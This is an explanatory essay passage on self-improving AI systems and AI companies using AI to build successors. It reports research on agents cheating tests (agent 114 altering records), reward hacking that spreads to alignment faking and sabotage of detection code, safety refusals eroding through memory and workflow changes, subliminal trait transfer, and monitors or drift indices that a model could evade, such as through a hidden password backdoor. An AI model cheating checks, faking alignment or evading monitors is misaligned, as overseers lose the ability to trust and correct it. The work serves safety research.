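Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept it from affecting the host computer. They imposed time limits, restricted its internet access and allowed it to edit only its own Python code. The archive preserved every change, so people could trace where a behaviour came from. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour. The hyperagents ran under similar restrictions, and the researchers published the logs.

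These measures are good evidence that the experiments were safe. They don't guarantee that the agents pursued what their makers wanted, since agent 114 cheated on its test without leaving the sandbox. The hyperagents never saw the final test tasks, but they could still have gamed the tasks they practised on, as Zhang and colleagues note.

Human review worked because there were at most a few hundred agents, so people could read their changes. *Hyperagents* warns that self-improving systems could change faster than people can check them, and that the present safeguards may become "strained or infeasible". The DGM's safety case also rests partly on the limits of the models available at the time. That part of the case is already weaker, because Wang and colleagues ran their system with GPT-5. They write that an agent free to rewrite itself "may eventually change in unexpected ways".

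The same methods could also improve safety. Agent 96 made real progress in reducing invented tool use, although the run that produced it also produced agent 114. Another idea is to give an agent a supervisor, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent had. This second model checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from its task, and could stop it, but the supervisor was part of the code that the agent could rewrite.

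The DGM's developers suggest making one part of the system unchangeable and giving it the power to evaluate and halt the rest. Lenat did something similar when he protected part of EURISKO's code. The unchangeable part would need to include both the evaluator and the records it relies on, because agent 114 left the checking functions intact and changed only the records available to them.

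## Models retrained on their own outputs and experience

The researchers who ran the Darwin Gödel Machine caught agent 114 cheating because they could read the changes it had made to its code. Retraining a model leaves no such record. It shifts billions of weights by small amounts, and nobody can reliably tell from the new weights which shifts made the model better at programming and which made it more likely to write malware. Developers have to test the model to find out how its behavior changed, and they may not think to test for the behavior that did.

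Stored memories are easier to inspect than changes to a model's weights, because the scaffold stores them as text. But an agent's behaviour depends on which memories it retrieves together and what the model infers from them. For example, the note "The customer asked for a refund, got one and gave five stars" is accurate and harmless by itself, but twenty similar notes may lead a service agent to offer refunds to customers who didn't ask for them.

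### Safety before and after self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes astray and leads to unwanted or harmful results. They studied four routes: changes to an agent's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. For three of these they compared the same system before and after:

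| Route | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7-billion coding model | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 14-billion coding model | Refuses to write malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 14-billion general model | Responds safely to harmful requests | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Completes unsafe actions (lower is safer) | 39.5% | 55.3% |
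| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Every tested version of Absolute Zero, in which a model invents its own programming tasks, became less safe. Shao and colleagues point out that safety can decline even when the self-generated data contain nothing openly harmful. They repeated the training for 200 steps, tested the models every ten, and found that the decline was gradual. They suspect that safety training is shallow and that constant reward for finishing tasks weakens it. However, the coding models had little caution to lose because they initially refused only about a third of the malicious requests.

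SEAgent's rate of unsafe actions rose in most categories, including from 18% to 71% on phishing websites, but fell from 44% to 13% on CAPTCHA tests. With only 140 cases across ten categories, the figures for single categories are rough.

The memory result is more surprising because the model's weights never changed and it had previously refused almost every malicious request. SE-Agent spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems and recorded the strategies that worked. With those notes in its prompt, it refused barely half of the malicious requests. Attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%, so in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor carried out the harmful request.

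Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. The researchers found in its logs that it had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. It then treated refunds as the way to please customers, a form of reward hacking it had learned during the job. In a separate test, seven leading models read short histories in which a bad practice had usually earned good ratings. On average they followed the bad practice 71.8% of the time, but never did so without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the test measures how easily a bad memory misleads a model but not how often an agent would form one.

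The workflow result has a simple explanation. AFlow, which searches for better workflows, was improving scores on harmless programming problems, and it settled on producing three answers and combining them. The combining step favoured the most detailed answer, and a refusal is never the most detailed. If each of three independent answers had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the system refused only when all three did, it would refuse

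$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Three answers to one request are not really independent, so the match is partly luck, but a step that looks innocuous to anyone reading the workflow can remove most of a model's refusals.

The tool tests had no earlier baseline for comparison. Eight models each made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task where security mattered. Across 25 such pairs of tasks, they behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Agents were also poor at vetting other people's code. When researchers inserted malicious code into popular software projects, the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of them.

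Simple remedies reduced the damage but did not undo it. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A round of safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's score from 59.5% to 62.75% on a test where it had started at 64%. An explicit instruction to check for danger worked best, raising the rejection of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69%. None of these agents tried to protect its earlier refusals, although the theory of goal preservation predicts that an agent would do so if it valued them and could foresee what an update would do.

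### Larger tests in 2026

SE-Agent's notes made its prompt longer, and long prompts can change a model's behaviour whatever they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, controlled for this. They gave agents memories drawn only from harmless tasks, then sent them harmful requests. In a third condition they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded with web-browsing agents:

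| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories caused nearly all of the rise. Retrieving more of them at once made things worse, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. When Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe, they found that most often the agent had followed a routine from a memory, such as how to light a fire in a simulated house, when it should have stopped. But in 18% to 39% of the flips in the household tests, the agent had learned from its memories to format commands properly, and had been "safe" before only because its commands failed. Some of the apparent loss of caution is therefore an increase in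 competence, though the harm to a user would be the same.

Memories of refusing harmful tasks made the agents more careful, but the agents then refused harmless tasks too.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) compared each self-improving personal assistant with an identical one that could not update itself. The assistants worked with a fictional person's emails, finances and medical records. Self-improvement raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the updated assistants failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while the ones that could not update failed none.

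The twins' zero failures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers searched for tests that the twin would pass. Over all 3,435 candidate tests, including the discarded ones, the updated agents failed 32% and the twins 24%. This comparison is fairer, but it may also exaggerate the gap, because the search favoured tasks that would separate the two. Tools and skills that the agents wrote themselves caused the most failures. One tool for sharing records removed private details only if the agent requested it, whereas removal had previously been the default.

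Deliberate attacks can have a similar lasting effect. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, mixed malicious tasks with harmless ones and let agents save what they learned as reusable skills. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and asks the agent to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone requests the standard scripts for a new project, and the agent includes the one that leaks the files. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a fresh session made up only of harmless tasks. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, a far higher share than most agents would encounter, and all the agents ran on the same foundation model. Checking each skill both when the agent saved it and before the agent reused it cut the rate of harm in fresh sessions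 from 21.3% to 4.0%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them, so filtering the data can fail to keep out faults. They called this subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, and it often came to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as a typical reply from a student.

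Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same starting model but not when they came from different ones, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the shared starting weights be θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is

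$$\delta^{T}\left(\eta J^{T}J\,\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the input is about. Learning to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the part of δ that concerns cats. The argument doesn't hold when the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, because the same weight may have a different function in the two models.

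Later work has turned the condition from a strict requirement into a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models whose starting weights and training order they could vary separately. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
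|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another model family. Traits seem to transfer between families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

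Part of the hidden signal is evidently that a biased teacher produces some numbers more often than others, though no human reader would connect those numbers with an animal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. These kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated instructions. The answers were written by a copy of the model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. The trained model remained far less accurate than the copy, and a model from another family did not improve.

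Self-improving systems are close to the worst case, because a new version usually starts from the same weights as the version that wrote its training data. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a trait that resembles the teacher's without matching it, so over many generations a preference could change as well as persist. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, which are harmless and easy to measure, but a trait that nobody had thought to look for would be much harder to notice.

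### When learning to cheat changes more than cheating

Agent 114's trick stayed in its code because its foundation model was frozen. If the system had also trained the model on that success, the effects might have spread. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, tested what happens when a model learns to cheat during training.

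Researchers first taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by adding documents that described the tricks to its training data or by describing them in its instructions. One trick made the program exit early with a signal that the test software treats as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward, on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own products and knew to be vulnerable to these tricks. They did not train the model to do anything worse than cheat on tests.

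At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores got worse on tests of quite different misbehaviour. When researchers asked it about its goals, about half of its private reasoning involved pretending to share theirs. Given a realistic programming job helping to build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

The usual remedy fixed only what it covered. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, while much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Three other measures did help:

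- preventing the cheating in the first place, for example by closing the loopholes or penalising their use;
- including a wider range of situations in the safety training;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat during training, cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. According to the researchers, a model learns from human text that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, so when it cheats against its makers' wishes, training strengthens those other behaviours too. Cheating with permission doesn't imply bad character, so it is less likely to generalise to other misbehaviour.

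The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and made sure the model knew the tricks, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. It does give more reason to worry about an undetected loophole in any system that retrains on its own successes, because the model might sabotage the tools its makers use to check it as well as inflate its scores.

### Rare cases that disappear

Models trained on their own outputs can also lose some of what earlier versions learned. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described this in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

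The process starts with rare cases. Suppose a model learns from 100 texts, of which 90 concern common subjects and ten each concern a different rare one. It learns the proportions perfectly, so it writes about each rare subject 1% of the time. The next model learns from 100 texts that the first one wrote. The chance that a particular rare subject is missing from them is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

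A subject that is missing once has a probability of zero in every later generation. The average number of rare subjects left falls quickly:

| Generation | Rare subjects left, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Original texts | 10 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

Chance alone removes the subjects in this example, since no model makes a mistake. The surviving rare subjects take up more of the text, so rare subjects together still make up 10% of it on average, and someone who tracked only that total would miss the loss. Real models also make errors, which the next generation learns as facts.

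The main reply is that few developers would throw away their original data. If each new model in the example learned from the original 100 texts as well as 100 new ones, every rare subject would have at least one text in 200 and could never vanish. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor deterioration when they kept 10% of the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation adds the same amount of data. If new data replace the old, the error after ten generations is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total and adds about 1/*n*² of the original error, so the sum stays below

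$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first error, however many generations follow. They found the same contrast in experiments with language and image models.

An outside check can also prevent collapse, as the rules of the game did for AlphaZero. Most self-improving systems have either original data or a checker, so they can avoid total collapse, but they may not be able to avoid losing rare behaviors such as refusals. Refusals are rare in the record of an agent's ordinary work, and a system that learns only from completed tasks has no examples of them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents became careful again when memories of refusals were added.

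### Can anyone measure goal drift?

If drift can be gradual and invisible in the weights, makers need a gauge for it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that halts self-improvement when it passes a threshold. It is a weighted average of four differences between the system's current answer and its first:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

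The first term compares numerical representations of the two texts, and the second compares recent answers as a group with the early ones. The third covers length and layout, and the last covers word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and the threshold, 0.44, using a small set of answers in which people had marked substantial drift.

In the experiment, a model with eight billion weights worked on 189 tasks. It answered, received feedback and an instruction to improve, and answered again, up to 20 times. Scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35.

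These results provide little evidence about goals, because every term in the index measures text. Suppose the task is to write a program that checks passwords. The model might reorganise a clumsy program into a clear one that does exactly the same thing. Differences of 0.25 in meaning, 0.5 in distribution, 0.8 in structure and 0.6 in vocabulary would give an index of 0.48, and the process would halt, even though the revision is harmless. The model might instead add a short line that makes the program also accept a secret password chosen by the model. This revision is dangerous, but it hardly changes the text, so all four differences might be 0.02 or less. The index would then be far below the threshold, and the process would continue.

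The experiment has other gaps. The model's weights never changed, so no successor could have inherited a different goal. A run halts when the index crosses the threshold, which partly explains the low averages. Sahoo and colleagues assume that drift would be worse without their safeguards, but they ran no comparison. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%. They acknowledge that the index can only detect departures from the starting behaviour, which may itself be wrong, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed.

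SAHOO's second safeguard checks each answer against a list of explicit rules. This comes closer to measuring behavior, but it can catch only violations of rules that someone has written. It recorded no violations in programming or mathematics and 170 in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications.

Das and colleagues ran an updated agent beside an unchanged copy, which let them compare what the two did. They also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning for risks the agent noticed but left unresolved. With one model, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from altered memories or operating rules but only 55% of the harm from tools the agent had made, because a faulty tool can leak private data even when the agent's reasoning about the task looks sound.

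## AI companies that use AI to build its successors

Between one model and the next, an AI company can now change the weights, the scaffold, the training data, the training code and, more slowly, the chips. Retraining a model on its own outputs is only one part of this process. Researchers choose a direction, agents built on the current model write code and run experiments, and automated tests and human reviewers check the results. The company then uses those results and a great deal of compute to train a new model, which helps build the next one. People still choose the goals and decide what to release.

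Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company came to use AI to develop AI. For the first two years, Anthropic's staff wrote their code themselves. From 2023 they used chatbots to generate short snippets, which they copied into their editors. Coding agents began to edit whole files in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents could run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only when Claude, Anthropic's model, could both suggest and run code. AI had therefore been helping for some time before the effect showed in the totals, as the growth model predicts when a weak system works alongside many people.

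By the time AI had a visible effect on the development of its successors, its intelligence was no longer modest. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding half the time. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had the same success rate on tasks that take 12 hours. Most of the early improvement came from people and growing amounts of compute, so the companies' experience is poor evidence about whether a weak system could have improved as much on its own.

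### What Anthropic's figures measure

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because the remainder includes code from other automatic tools. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave two possible reasons. Claude might use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, and it might be speeding people up enormously on low-stakes code that nobody would otherwise have written and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor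 of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer work on them for four years, so it didn't save that much time. Standard economic formulas convert the code figures into a speed-up of roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times for researchers, before any correction for Claude's extra lines.

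In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought this was somewhat too high. METR had little faith in an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, because of its sample size, its framing and the general difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up accurately.

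A fixed test avoids some of these problems. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, but it covers only work where someone else has already set the goal and success can be measured by running time.

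In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure how much of the company's entire research and development AI performs. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise.

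AI led about 26% of the work in this sense, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Small classification errors can't explain such a large rise. However, the figure is partly based on Claude's own judgement, and it doesn't measure how much each task matters, so the remaining 74% could include most of the decisions that determine whether a new model is any good.

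### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

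*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent can spend all day on something that fails or that nobody needed, so this isn't equivalent to giving each researcher three extra colleagues. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments it produces. It says people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

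OpenAI wrote in the post that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, an admission that Fortune (2026) highlighted. OpenAI also wrote that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue.

### Faster progress than people forecast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which counts of code and tasks don't measure. A small team with access to internal data spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and studying benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95%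 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that guess is right, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times the old rate.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the main reasons for caution. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate of progress, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure, which matters most for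 deciding whether the faster progress is recursive self-improvement or has other causes.

If the estimate is right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Capability depends on both software and training compute. Let *s* be the old growth rate from better software and *k* the growth rate from added compute. If total growth doubles while *k* stays the same, software has to improve faster by a factor of

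$$\frac{2(s+k)-k}{s} = 2 + \frac{k}{s}$$

To double the overall pace of AI progress while compute grows at its old rate, software progress must become 3 times as fast if software and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better software requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as effective. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary gain today at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and the staff's figure has the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

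Few people had predicted a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected progress to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. Mowshowitz was unsurprised and thought others should have believed what the companies were already saying. He adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included.

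Anthropic had calculated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as a roughly 40-fold gain and argued that a fivefold gain would probably be enough. Later figures suggest that progress doubled with a gain of around tenfold, which is closer to Redwood's estimate than to Anthropic's.

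In November, Anthropic also told investors that it had failed to spot past accelerations promptly and might fail to again, in an amendment to its stock-market listing documents reported by IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Burtsev's model predicts this difficulty for an organisation that has only just crossed the threshold, where self-sustaining growth looks much like ordinary progress. This matters in practice because the company's safety policy depends on recognising the threshold when it arrives.

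That policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI plausibly accounts for the change. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the definition but that no existing model had done so. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. The central estimate of the speedup is 1.9 times, with a possible range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reasonable person could conclude either that the rate of progress has doubled or that it hasn't.

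A year of faster progress could be the start of compounding gains or a temporary speedup, and the two would look the same at this stage. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra and Mowshowitz both observe that a simple extrapolation leads to extremely capable systems within about a year. To distinguish compounding from a temporary speedup, researchers would need to see progress accelerate again after the current agents have had their full effect, without a matching increase in compute or staff.

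### Too much code and too many ideas

Speeding up one part of the work has shifted the delay to the slower parts, as Amdahl's law predicts. At Anthropic, agents produced code faster than people could review it. The company responded by having Claude review every proposed change before it merges. It tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

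Claude's review is a useful safety net, but it means that the same family of models now writes most of the code and checks it. The writer and the reviewer may share blind spots, as both sides did in KataGo's practice games, so a flaw that Claude misses while writing could also get past its review. Human reviewers might miss it too, but they would be less likely to miss exactly the same things as Claude.

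Anthropic staff working with capable models came up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue. Experiments now take very little staff time but still need compute, so choosing which ones to run has become a larger part of a researcher's job. Some employees find it hard to follow what their agents have done. One told colleagues that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

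The same pressure affects supervision of the agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. According to IT之家, a monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. This may be sensible if the automatic ranking is good, but a person is unlikely to see misbehaviour of a kind that the ranking doesn't recognise.

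Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused harm.

### Running experiments and choosing them

How fully AI can build its own successors depends on whether it can take over research as well as coding. Anthropic's most striking evidence that it can comes from an April 2026 experiment on the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This problem stands in for the future one of people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

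The score in this experiment is the share of a gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result of the method} - \text{weak supervisor's own result}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor's own result}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right by itself, and the strong model gets 80% when it learns from correct answers. A method that takes the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23% of the gap, which would correspond to a score of about 65% in this example. A team of agents recovered 97%, which would correspond to about 79%.

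The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked in parallel and shared their findings on a common forum. They devised every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Altogether the agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people working ordinary weeks would have put in about 80 hours, roughly a tenth of the agents' time.

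The more serious limitation is that the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method can recover nearly all of the gap on one set of small models because it suits their peculiarities, just as a scaffold can overfit the tasks used to select it. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for methods when they have a clear score to improve, but weaker evidence that those methods will help a company train its next model.

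Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement when choosing goals, though its evidence from smaller decisions is more hopeful. The company collected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude's suggestion against the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview, five months later. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

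The models are evidently improving at choosing the next step within a project, but that is a different skill from deciding which project deserves a month of work. Anthropic argues that choosing projects well may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. Even if Claude's judgement never matched a good researcher's, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions for much more work.

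This argument is reasonable about speed but less reassuring about safety. A poor choice of capability research wastes compute, but the mistake soon shows up in benchmark scores. Mistakes in choosing safety research can be harder to notice, because the resulting method may work on every known test without fixing the failures nobody has found yet. If agents speed up capability research more than safety research, models could become more capable faster than anyone learns to control them.

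### Expectations and warnings

Anthropic's June essay sets out three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because judgement does not improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of its measures have levelled off yet. In the second, people continue to set directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks the evidence currently points to this future.

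In the third future, AI systems design and train their own successors, at a pace largely determined by available compute. Anthropic is least sure about alignment in this future. A well-aligned system might find better safety methods than people have, or be wise enough to stop. Alternatively, the occasional misalignment of today's models could compound from one generation to the next, and subliminal learning is one way it could spread unnoticed. Anthropic accepts that it might lack the tools to tell which was happening.

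In September 2026, a large group of researchers asked governments, in the GovAI paper, to prepare for something like the third future. Its contributors included Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They point out that only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Years of progress might then take months or less.

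They do not claim that this will happen. Olson notes that they name several things that could prevent it, including limited compute, tasks that are hard to automate and the time that training runs take. The case for acting early is that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Among other measures, the group wants auditors inside the companies, mandatory reports on how much research AI performs, and a way to slow or stop dangerous experiments. Anthropic had difficulty noticing its own acceleration, which is a good argument for the auditors and the reports.

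Effects outside the companies could come more slowly. Anthropic predicts in its June essay that bottlenecks in the wider world will still set the pace for most people, since even a highly intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades. But a system that escaped human control inside a company would not have to wait for hospitals and schools to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but a weaker reason to expect time to correct mistakes in the laboratory.

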